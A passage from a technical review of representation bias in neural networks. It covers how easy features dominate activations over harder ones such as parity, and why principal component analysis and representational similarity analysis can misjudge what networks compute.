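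*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the learning of parities with equations like those for the linear network. It gives each parity task its own mode, and the weaker modes are learned later, as in the linear network. This describes the order in which a network learns several parities, but it assumes the difficult part, which is finding each parity from the raw bits.

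### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to favor simple functions. Most research on it concerns features that compete to predict one label, where the model may never learn the complicated feature. Some of the proofs are still relevant when a model learns both features, because the two cases share the early part of training.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, and a "three-slab" feature, in which one class lies between two groups of the other, needs two. They analyzed data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates, where the linear and three-slab coordinates each determine the label. They proved that after a fixed number of training steps, a network with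 one hidden layer of rectifiers classifies almost perfectly, but its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

The slab closely resembles parity. If its two outer groups are equally common, the slab coordinate is uncorrelated with the label, so a linear unit gets no signal from it. The network solves the task with the linear coordinate, which removes the errors that might have driven it to learn the slab, so it never learns the slab. In the experiment with separate outputs, the errors on parity remain until the network learns it, so the network still learns parity, but late, after the same slow start.

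Shah and colleagues tested the limits of this preference by training networks on one linear feature and 249 five-slab features. The networks relied on the linear feature alone. In another test, they added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each seven-slab feature predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the linear feature was removed. These results come from synthetic data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which examines the dominant components in a spectral analysis of training, has since cast doubt on how exclusively networks rely on such simple features in images.

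In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) attribute such preferences to a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, is more available but less predictive than the feature the designer had in mind. They generated inputs from two hidden variables and made one more available by amplifying it or by applying nonlinear transformations to the other. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on the less predictive feature is justified.

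Networks could favour a less predictive feature if it was available enough. They over-relied on a feature that predicted 85% of labels when it was 64 times as strong in the input as one that predicted 90%. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. An image classifier showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square, favouring the shape that covered more pixels.

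Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that, among idealized networks with one very wide hidden layer, linear networks have no availability bias, while rectifier networks always favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The rectifier result relies on a simplified formula for the network and on data tightly clustered within each class, and the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. Their description of shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures goes beyond this result. The idealization also treats training as a regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, so it can predict the network's outputs but cannot show how training redistributes variance in the hidden layer.

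Outside synthetic data, the two causes are also hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label rose. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

### Parities with noisy labels

Paren's study uses parity as the feature and sets its predictivity and availability independently. Each parity depends on about half of a string of d bits. A longer string makes the parity less available, and flipping a fraction of the labels makes it less predictive. The study consists of more than 50,000 training runs on perceptrons and transformers.

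Longer parities were harder for both the perceptrons and the transformers. The perceptrons reliably learned parities up to d = 16 with 8,000 examples and up to d = 22 with 80,000. The transformers, when limited to 10,000 training steps, instead did best with 8,000 examples, and they failed on strings of 12 bits or more when every batch was new. At d = 18 with 80,000 examples, they got only 51% of the training examples right, so they had barely begun to learn rather than overfitted. They learned the same parity perfectly when training time was increased in proportion to the data.

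This matters for the explanation by learning order because a feature missing from a network trained for a fixed time may be one the network can learn but has not learned yet. Paren hypothesizes that more varied data increases the noise in each gradient relative to the signal, which would fit the calculation above, but did not test this.

Some runs tested competing features. In one, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one always matched it. A majority vote of the five would be right about 68% of the time if their errors are independent, so using the long parity would raise accuracy from about 68% to 100%. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network still had trouble using the long parity once it reached 10 bits, unless the short parities had only two bits each. With unlimited fresh data, the perceptrons improved but the transformers often got worse. When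 there were only two parities, one of them 8 bits long and 85% predictive, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case once they had 80,000 examples. The availability of easier features delays the use of a more predictive one, but in these two-parity runs more data and training overcame the delay.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds a more lasting obstacle when the noise is in the inputs. It describes simple functions as those with low sensitivity, whose values rarely change when one input bit flips. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any relevant bit always changes its value. The paper argues that transformers' preference for insensitive functions makes them fundamentally less able to learn some Boolean functions from noisy inputs, even where the data would allow it.

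### Why a late feature stays weak

Learning a feature late does not by itself give it low variance. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the hidden activity for a mode is proportional to √a, so the variance it contributes is proportional to a, which reaches s when learning is complete. Modes of strength 1 and 0.1 therefore end up with a tenfold difference in variance. The order of learning has no lasting effect in this network, so training the weak mode first and then adding the strong one would give the same shares of variance. Two modes of equal strength, the closest linear counterpart of two equally demanding outputs, would have equal shares. The lasting effect of training order that Lampinen and colleagues measured must come from something this theory omits.

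In the usual order of training, the variance explained by the easy feature keeps growing while the network learns the parity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the parity first, the variance explained by its input patterns showed a similar late growth. Learning a second feature seems to amplify what the network has already learned, perhaps because the new computation uses units that are already active. They also suggest that later layers favour the features that earlier layers represent strongly, which would add to any early advantage, but both ideas are conjectures.

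The starting weights could also matter. Before training, a random network already passes on single bits in a readable form. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks given two equally predictive image features usually come to favour the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. However, the feature learned first does not always dominate, since some image networks learn colour first but end up devoting more variance to shape.

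Lampinen and colleagues could remove the gap only because they knew both features in advance. They had to retrain the network on the hard feature first and then list every input pattern that mattered to it. Researchers looking for unknown features in a finished language model can't do either.

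## Where the bias holds, weakens or reverses

The tenfold gap between the easy feature and the parity comes from one kind of small network, trained in one way. Lampinen and colleagues also varied the network's design and training, and trained transformers and image classifiers to output several features at once. Simpler features usually explained more of the variance in the activations, but in one image task the hardest feature explained the most.

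### Changing the small network

Deeper perceptrons had larger gaps between the easy and the hard feature. Widening the layers made little difference. The gap was slightly smaller when the units applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of a rectifier. It was somewhat larger when the starting weights were smaller. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, left the pattern much the same.

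The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, hardly mattered on its own, but it did matter in combination with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Under plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, the easy feature kept its lead at every dropout rate at which the networks could learn. Under most other optimizers, including the widely used Adam, the lead disappeared or reversed at moderate to high dropout rates. With Adam and moderate dropout, the networks had a slight bias towards the hard feature.

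This reversal appeared only when training had fully converged. When the networks got 90 to 95% of unseen parities right, the easy feature still dominated under every optimizer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect models trained on complex tasks, which usually stop short of full convergence, to resemble that earlier stage. They do not explain the reversal. Dropout adds noise, which hurts a faint feature more than a strong one, so it might lead a network to strengthen the parity. But that would not explain why the gap remains under plain gradient descent.

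### Transformers on letters, brackets and sentences

The transformers in the 2024 study had an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answers one after another. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance at the last layer of each. In the decoder, they measured each feature when the network output it, so different features were measured on different activations, unlike in the perceptrons.

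The simplest task used strings of 40 letters. The network had to report eight features, each depending on a separate stretch of the string. The easiest was whether one to four letters exactly matched a target. A harder one was whether all but one of the letters matched, and the hardest was whether the number of matches was odd. In the decoder, simpler features again explained more variance. In the encoder, no feature explained much variance, but harder features explained less, and features that involved more letters generally explained more. These biases persisted with dropout, even in networks that converged to over 99% accuracy.

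Features that the decoder output earlier also explained more of the variance in its activations than those it output later, while the encoder showed little effect. Lampinen and colleagues shuffled the output order for each of 128 datasets, so difficulty cannot account for this. Two features of the same difficulty and role can therefore explain different amounts of variance merely because one is output first.

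The second task used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The network's outputs were the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the greatest depth, and three facts about structure, including the greatest depth. The first two features make a good comparison because both are bracket types, but only the second requires working out the nesting. In the decoder, the type of the first bracket explained much more variance than any feature that involved structure. In the encoder, the order was nearly reversed, and the greatest depth explained the most variance.

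The networks did not learn every bracket feature perfectly, so some features might be weaker only because the networks learned them less well. Lampinen and colleagues found no clear relation between a feature's accuracy and its variance across 32 runs, but accuracy varied too little for this to be a sensitive check.

In the third task, the network took English sentences from a simple grammar as input and output properties such as the sentence's structure, its tense and which noun filled each role. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder. In the decoder, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, although both answers require finding the right noun. Whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative also explained more than whether it was in the present or past tense. Lampinen and colleagues attribute both differences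 to the number of possible answers, since each answer in effect has its own output unit.

Simple geometry accounts for part of this effect. Suppose that a feature has k equally common values, and that the average activations for any two of them are a distance d apart. The feature then contributes

(d²/2)(1 − 1/k)

to the variance. That is 0.25d² for two values and 0.33d² for three, and it approaches 0.5d² as k grows. At the same separation, a feature with many possible values therefore explains at most twice as much variance as a yes-or-no feature. A larger difference means that the network has also moved the values further apart.

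The encoder's preference for structure may not be a representation bias in the strict sense. A network has to find the greatest depth to report the bracket there, and it has to work out a sentence's structure to report which noun is the subject. Both structural features can therefore help with other answers besides their own, which gives them a larger role in the encoder than the features they outweigh. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based partly on their results with images.

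### Colour, texture and shape

In the image experiments, Lampinen and colleagues drew single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to output all three properties. Colour was the easiest to learn because it can be read from any one pixel of the object, and shape was the slowest.

A plain convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, represented colour most strongly. The bias was strong at the final pooling layer, where the network combines information from across the image, and weaker at the last hidden layer. A ResNet, which adds residual connections to this design, represented shape most strongly. It also learned colour first, and colour briefly dominated its activations before shape overtook it. Learning order cannot explain this result, because shape, the feature the network learned last, ended up with the most variance.

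Lampinen and colleagues tentatively propose that residual connections favour features that a network has to gather from a large area of the input. That would fit the shape bias in ResNets and the structural bias in transformer encoders, which also have residual connections. It would also fit the lack of such a shift in residual perceptrons, whose inputs have no spatial layout. But the ResNet was much deeper than the plain network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residual connections.

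The shape bias was also fragile. It weakened when the ResNet only had to sort each property into two groups instead of ten classes. When the image also contained two objects that the network could ignore, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. The network, the features and the yes-or-no answers were the same with and without these objects, so the objects alone reversed the bias.

In another task with three objects, the networks output the properties of one object and whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. All the answers were binary, so that the number of possible answers would not affect the results. At the pooling layer, the basic properties explained more variance than the relations in both kinds of network, but the differences had almost vanished by the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues consider the bias towards basic properties more consistent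 than any preference among colour, texture and shape.

The shape bias in the ResNet's activations is separate from the well-known texture bias in image classifiers' behaviour. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 follows the texture on 70 to 80% of trials when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture. That test allows only one answer, based on either shape or texture, whereas the networks in the 2024 study had to output both.

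### Features that are readable before training

Hermann and Lampinen studied this kind of competition in 2020, using similar images and two convolutional networks, the older AlexNet and a ResNet-50. They first tested which properties a linear probe could read from the upper layers of the untrained networks. It read colour best, then shape, then texture. The probe read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A second set of images showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The probe identified either letter from the same layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing.

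Training a network to predict one property made that property easier to read and the others harder, though the others could still be read with better-than-chance accuracy. When two properties predicted the label equally well, both networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some cases the less favoured property became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

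A ResNet can therefore favour colour when colour and shape compete, yet use more variance to represent shape when it has to output both. Texture was the hardest property in the 2020 study, but shape was the hardest in the 2024 study, where Lampinen and colleagues used simpler textures and shapes and did not rotate them. A feature's difficulty depends on the images as well as the kind of property.

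In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bits, networks relied more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one, which was not the best strategy. If the two features err independently, a network does best by following the hard one whenever they disagree, so the easy one is useless. The networks did come to rely mainly on the hard feature when the easy one was even less reliable. The supplementary material for *What shapes feature representations?* traces this process with an easy feature that matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and could not read the hard one at all. The networks learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as they learned the hard one.

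When the easy feature dominated, even nonlinear probes trained on eight times as much data as the networks recovered the hard feature only slightly better than linear probes did. However, the networks had only 256 training examples, and Paren's later results with two parities suggest that more data would help the better feature dominate.

### An image classifier trained on photographs

All of these experiments used artificial data. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Nobody has a list of the features such a network computes, so they used a method related to sparse autoencoders to split its penultimate layer's activations into 10,000 components. Each component has a direction in the layer and a non-negative value z for each image. Fel and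 colleagues call these components features, but the method produces them and they need not match the properties the network computes.

They defined a component's complexity by how late in the network a linear probe can read it:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ

Here n is the number of layers they probed, and Iₗ is the information about z that a linear probe can extract from layer l. For the probes they used, Iₗ equals the variance of z multiplied by the share of it that the probe predicts. If z has a variance of 1, its complexity is 0 when a probe can predict it perfectly at every layer, and 0.75 when a probe can predict it perfectly in the last quarter of the layers but not at all before that.

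The simplest components responded to things like grass, sky, lines and watermarks, and the most complex responded to whiskers, insect legs and ears. Simple components formed early in the network and then passed through the residual connections almost unchanged, while the network built up complex ones gradually. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a loosely similar pattern in language models, where features in deeper layers need longer descriptions.

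Complex components also became readable later in training: the correlation between complexity and time to emerge was nearly 0.5. They also mattered less to the network's decisions. Fel and colleagues measured a component's importance by multiplying its value z by its weight in the predicted class's score, then averaging the size of the result. Importance was unrelated to complexity after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but after 90 epochs the most important components were mostly simple.

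These results agree with the small experiments on learning order, but they are weaker evidence of representation bias. The importance measure combines three things: the weight the output gives a component, the size of the component's values, and the number of images it is present in. Low importance can come from any of them, but only small values would be the bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the effect of prevalence. The method's components were also fitted to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible, so it may have missed faint features altogether.

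The direction of causation is also uncertain. During training, the most important 1% of components became simpler, as the network came to compute them in earlier layers. Some components may therefore be simple because they are important, rather than the reverse.

Fel and colleagues also removed components from the network, starting with the most complex. Accuracy dropped noticeably, although few of the removed components were important individually. They call complex components that matter little individually but help as a group "support features". An analyst who kept only the components with the highest individual importance would discard many of these.

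### How often a language model sees a fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied prevalence in language models trained on ordinary text. They used three models with searchable training data, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

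o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the model's activations for the subject (France) at a middle layer, and o is the final activations from which the model produces the object (Paris). They calculated W and b from eight examples and chose the scale β separately for each relation. They then used the map to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give the answer for another subject, and called the success rate of these edits "causality".

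Causality rose with the number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text (correlation 0.82). Mean causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together an average of at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which Merullo and colleagues had earlier versions, the stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference. Linear maps also worked for some relations below the threshold.

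By the end of training, accuracy and causality were close for nearly all the relations, so a failed linear map usually meant that the model did not know the facts very well either. The most important exception here is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. A method that assumes one linear map for the whole relation would largely miss how the model recalls these facts.

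Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so something other than frequency may make common relations linear. They also did not measure variance, and a linear relation can still account for little variance. They leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still reports their finding without revision. Frequency also affects computations whose logic does not depend on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the parts of a language model that copy words from earlier in a text copy rare words less well.

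### Other evidence from language models

In a controlled experiment reported in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. Every model recalled over 99% of the facts in the language in which it had learned them, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which their activations grouped sentences by language, an easy feature, more than by meaning.

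Blum and colleagues predicted this outcome from the work of Saxe and of Lampinen. They expected language to dominate when it is easy to recognize and helps predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. When they added facts that made the answers depend more on the language, transfer was worse than when they added the same number of facts in a balanced way. Language and the facts play different roles in these models, so the experiment does not measure representation bias itself. But it shows that an easy feature can be strong in the activations of a model that also fails in ways that tests in a single language would not reveal.

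Raw variance is hard to interpret in real language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds about 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, compared with about 5% or less in untrained copies. A feature that explained 5% of the remaining variance would explain only about 0.35% of the total. A small share of the total would therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats a feature, though the ratio between two features' shares would still be meaningful if neither feature lay along the dominant direction.

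In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the eight highest-variance dimensions of the 768 in GPT-2's middle layers. This preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145. In the larger Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output, compared with about 3% for two random sets of that size. These results show that GPT-2's predictions depend on information in low-variance directions, but not that this information consists of hard or rare features.

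Two other studies concern learning order. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the components of the matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for each word. In the Pythia models it selected, 6.5% of the components peaked within the first 1,000 training steps and then fell to less than half their peak, so early learning does not guarantee lasting strength. Almost none did in OLMo-2-7B, but a control that started later in training gave a similarly low figure, so the difference may only reflect which stages of training were available. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes repeating difficult examples so that a language model learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace. This might narrow the gap in language models, since learning order contributes to it in perceptrons, but the proposal is about performance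 on new data, not variance.

None of these language-model studies compares an easy and a hard feature that the model computes equally accurately and that play the same role, so the table lists controlled measurements of variance separately from related evidence.

| Setting | Direction of the bias | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons without dropout | Towards easy features, more so in deeper networks | Strong: same role, equal accuracy, many variations |
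| Perceptrons with Adam and moderate dropout, at convergence | Slightly towards the hard feature | Moderate: controlled but unexplained |
| Transformer decoders | Towards features that are simpler, reported earlier or have more possible answers | Strong for letter strings, moderate for brackets and sentences |
| Transformer encoders | Towards structure, for brackets and sentences | Moderate: structure may also help with other answers |
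| Plain convolutional networks, one object | Towards colour | Strong, for synthetic images |
| ResNets, one object | Towards shape; reversed when other objects are present | Moderate: controlled, but the cause is uncertain |
| Both image networks, three objects | Towards basic properties over relations | Moderate: almost gone by the last hidden layer |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | Simple components more important | Indirect: importance also depends on role and prevalence |
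| OLMo and GPT-J | Common relations more often linear | Indirect: a correlation, without a measure of variance |
| Small transformers with two languages | Towards language, when it is easy to recognize and informative | Indirect: controlled, but roles differ |
| GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | High-variance directions are a poor guide to what the model needs | Indirect: no comparison of easy and hard features |

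## Errors in component analysis and in comparisons between networks

Many standard analyses keep the large patterns in a layer's activations and discard the small ones. Lampinen and colleagues tried several of these analyses on their small perceptrons, knowing in advance which features each one computed. Plots of the largest components hid the parity feature. Comparisons between networks mostly reflected easy features, and sometimes rated two networks that performed the same task as less similar than two that performed different tasks.

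### What the top components leave out

Researchers often first examine unfamiliar activations by plotting them along their first two principal components and looking for clusters. For the network that learned one easy bit and the parity of four others, this plot shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, with odd and even parity mixed in both. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network does something simple.

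To measure the loss, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top few components of one network's activations and checked its answers. With two components, the network got the easy feature right every time, but it needed at least four to answer better than chance about the parity. When they removed the top components and kept the rest, answers about the easy feature failed first. The information about the parity was therefore intact in components that analysts usually discard.

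PCA can hide a feature because of its rank among everything else that varies, as well as its share of the variance. If the easy feature explained 50% of the variance, the parity 5%, and many other directions about 1% each, the parity would be the second component and would show up in the plot despite its small share. In the trained networks, the easy feature occupied the first two components. This surprised Lampinen and colleagues because one component would have been enough. Activity that depends only on a two-valued feature varies along a single line, so the second component must also contain something else, such as variation whose size depends on the easy feature.

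The parity's rank got worse as the networks learned more easy features. With one easy feature, the parity separated along the third component. With two, three and four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth. (The network in the truncation test needed four components to answer correctly, not three, perhaps because its output layer also read part of the parity from the fourth.)

Lampinen and colleagues also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method that draws a two-dimensional map in which neighbouring points stay close together. It did better than PCA, and the parity was easy to see when there were few easy features. But each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so four easy features and the parity give 32. With that many combinations, the easy features still formed very clear clusters, but without labels for the parity it would have been hard to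 tell that another feature separated most of them. Lampinen and colleagues extrapolate from networks with at most five features to realistic models, which may use hundreds. They expect the noise of easier features to hide some important complex ones in plots of those models.

### Simplified models that pass familiar tests

An analyst who tested the truncated network on both features would notice that the parity answers had dropped to chance. The same check is weaker when the missing feature matters only occasionally. Suppose a model needs a certain hard feature for 2% of familiar inputs. A simplified copy without that feature could agree with the original on the other 98%, yet disagree on every item in a test made up of inputs that need it.

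Friedman and others described a similar pattern in a 2023 paper on "interpretability illusions", which Lampinen co-wrote. They simplified trained transformers with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, and found that the simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalization. In one simplification, they kept only the top principal components of a transformer's keys and queries, the vectors it compares to select which parts of the input to use. This could preserve the model's behaviour on familiar data but not on more challenging test sets.

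Lampinen and colleagues suggest that representation bias may be the reason. If the harder tests require more complex features, and those features explain less variance, a simplification based on PCA will tend to lose them first. This explanation has not been demonstrated. The evidence for it is the truncated perceptron, which shows that the mechanism is possible but not which features the simplified transformers lost. The explanation also fits only some of the results. Friedman and colleagues found cases in which the simplified version generalized better than the original, and losing a hard feature would explain these only if that feature had made the original model generalize worse.

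### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers also use activations to judge whether two systems work alike. They can't simply compare the systems unit by unit, because the twelfth unit of one network need not correspond to the twelfth unit of another, let alone to a particular cell in a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the need to match units, as the review *Representational geometry* explains, by comparing distances between activity patterns within each system. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps when the aim is to compare two systems:

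1. Present the same N stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli. These distances form the system's representational dissimilarity matrix, which has N(N − 1)/2 distinct entries, or 4,186 for a set of 92 images.
3. Correlate the entries of one matrix with the corresponding entries of the other. A high correlation means that stimuli that are close together in one system tend to be close together in the other.

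These distances depend on how strongly each system represents each feature. If a layer holds only an easy feature with an amplitude of 0.71 and a hard one with an amplitude of 0.22, as in the earlier examples, two inputs are 1.41 apart when they differ only in the easy feature, 0.45 apart when they differ only in the hard one, and 1.48 apart when they differ in both. Over random pairs of inputs, these distances have a correlation of 0.97 with those in a network that represents only the easy feature, and of 0.20 with those in a network that represents only the hard one. Judging by these RSA scores, the network would seem to do the easy task and hardly anything else.

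Trained networks gave the same kind of result. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that networks trained on both features resemble networks trained on the easy one alone. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both also looked very different from networks trained on the hard feature alone. They trained five networks for each combination. The similarity to easy-only networks reflects a shared computation, but it would be wrong to infer that the networks compute all the same things.

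The networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, each network learned several features. Networks that had learned the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easy features of the same input bits.

Exclusive or (XOR) shows how this can happen, because a network can compute it with either of two pairs of hidden units that produce different activity patterns. The table gives the distances between activity patterns for each pair of units, and for a third network whose units copy the two input bits, X and Y.

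| Two inputs (X, Y) | XOR from OR and NOT AND | XOR from "X and not Y" and "Y and not X" | X and Y reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differ in one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0,0 and 1,1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0,1 and 1,0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Over random pairs of inputs, the distances in the two XOR networks have a correlation of only 0.14. The distances in each XOR network have a correlation of 0.61 with those in the third network, although the third network does a different task and no linear output layer could calculate XOR from its units. RSA would therefore rate each XOR network as more similar to the third network than to the other XOR network.

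RSA often detects what a network has learned. Hermann and Lampinen applied it to image classifiers that each learned a single task, and the scores depended heavily on the task. Even when shape and texture were correlated in the training images, the scores depended most on the property the network had learned to report. Its failures occur when a network computes several features of unequal strength, or a feature that it could represent in several ways. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure and found that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions.

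### Other measures of similarity

Switching to a different measure of similarity does not appear to fix the problem. The distances above are Euclidean and therefore sensitive to variance, but Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two patterns, and when they correlated the ranks of the distances instead of their values. Hermann and Lampinen had also found much the same pattern with centered kernel alignment (CKA), another widely used measure.

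Some measures are less affected than others. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. They then tested whether a decoder could read the experiment's variables from the adjusted data. In one dataset, the CKA score came close to its maximum of 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. In a simpler test with two components of unequal variance, CKA captured the weaker one only at very high scores. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle, captured it at much lower scores.

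CKA gives the two-feature layer a similarity of 0.995 to the easy-only network and 0.10 to the hard-only one. Angular Procrustes, scaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 0.81 and 0.19. An analyst can tell from a score of 0.81 that something is missing, whereas 0.995 looks like a near-perfect match. But both measures rate the layer as far more similar to the easy-only network. There is also no fixed threshold for a good score. In tests by Cloos and colleagues, an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be good for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8.

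Lampinen and colleagues doubt that new measures alone will solve the problem, because one that ignored variance would introduce another large bias, towards noise.

### Equal functions, different activity

The XOR networks differ because the feature is nonlinear, but linear networks can differ just as much. Stretching the activity along one direction and shrinking the weights applied to it by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, as in the earlier example with the parity. More generally, suppose a two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ without changing the output. The hidden activity becomes Qh, which can change the distances between stimuli and therefore the RSA scores.

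Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden activity can vary while it performs the same task. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant without adding any error to the output. They also altered a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

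Braun and colleagues then followed linear networks on random walks through weights that all solve the same task. With few constraints on the weights, the RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. In the short version of the paper, they describe scores that drift in and out of statistical significance. The scores were stable only when the weights, or the hidden activity and output weights, were as small as possible. In those cases the training data fully determine the distances between stimuli. But the distances differ between these two kinds of network, so comparing one kind with the other gives an imperfect score even when both compute the same function.

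Linear regression, which tests how well one network's activations predict another's, had a similar problem. Its scores depended mainly on which kinds of solution the two networks used and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

Braun and colleagues chose the weights directly, without assumptions about how a network might learn them, so these results show what is possible rather than what training usually produces. Gradient descent may well favour small weights, for which comparisons are more reliable. The trained perceptrons are therefore better evidence that misleading scores arise in practice, while the linear analysis explains why a network's function does not rule them out.

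*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations guarantee similar functions, but it counts two representations as similar only if they are equally useful for reconstructing the whole input. An easy-only network that has lost the parity would fail this test when compared with a network that computes both features. The two XOR codes would also fail, since each discards a distinction that the other keeps. The guarantee is consistent with the failures of RSA, because a high RSA score does not show that two systems meet this much stricter definition.

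### Confounded stimuli

The choice of stimuli can also make RSA scores misleading. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that represents objects' shininess and another that represents their shape. If objects that are similarly shiny also have similar shapes, as glossy balloons and light bulbs do, the two systems will have similar distances between stimuli. RSA will then give them a high score even though they respond to different properties.

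They tested this with image classifiers. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained a second on the same task, but added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in the first network's activity also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network classified the altered photographs perfectly but was close to chance on the originals, so it had learned to use only the pixel. On the altered photographs, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the first network's distances, or when they tested the networks on the original photographs.

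Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. Networks that relied on a small added patch matched the macaque data as well as networks trained on natural images did. For the comparison with human data, they placed the pixels according to a hierarchy of categories, so that the positions for faces, for example, were closer to each other than to those for bodies. These networks matched the human data as well as an ordinary network did. The human result is the most worrying, because many properties of natural objects follow a similar hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape.

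This problem differs from representation bias because it could occur in a network that represented all its features equally strongly, and better stimuli could fix it. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they inserted the confounds by hand, so their experiments cannot show that confounds caused the high scores in published studies. They recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of stimuli and running controlled experiments to find out which properties each system uses.

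### Brains, models and the noise ceiling

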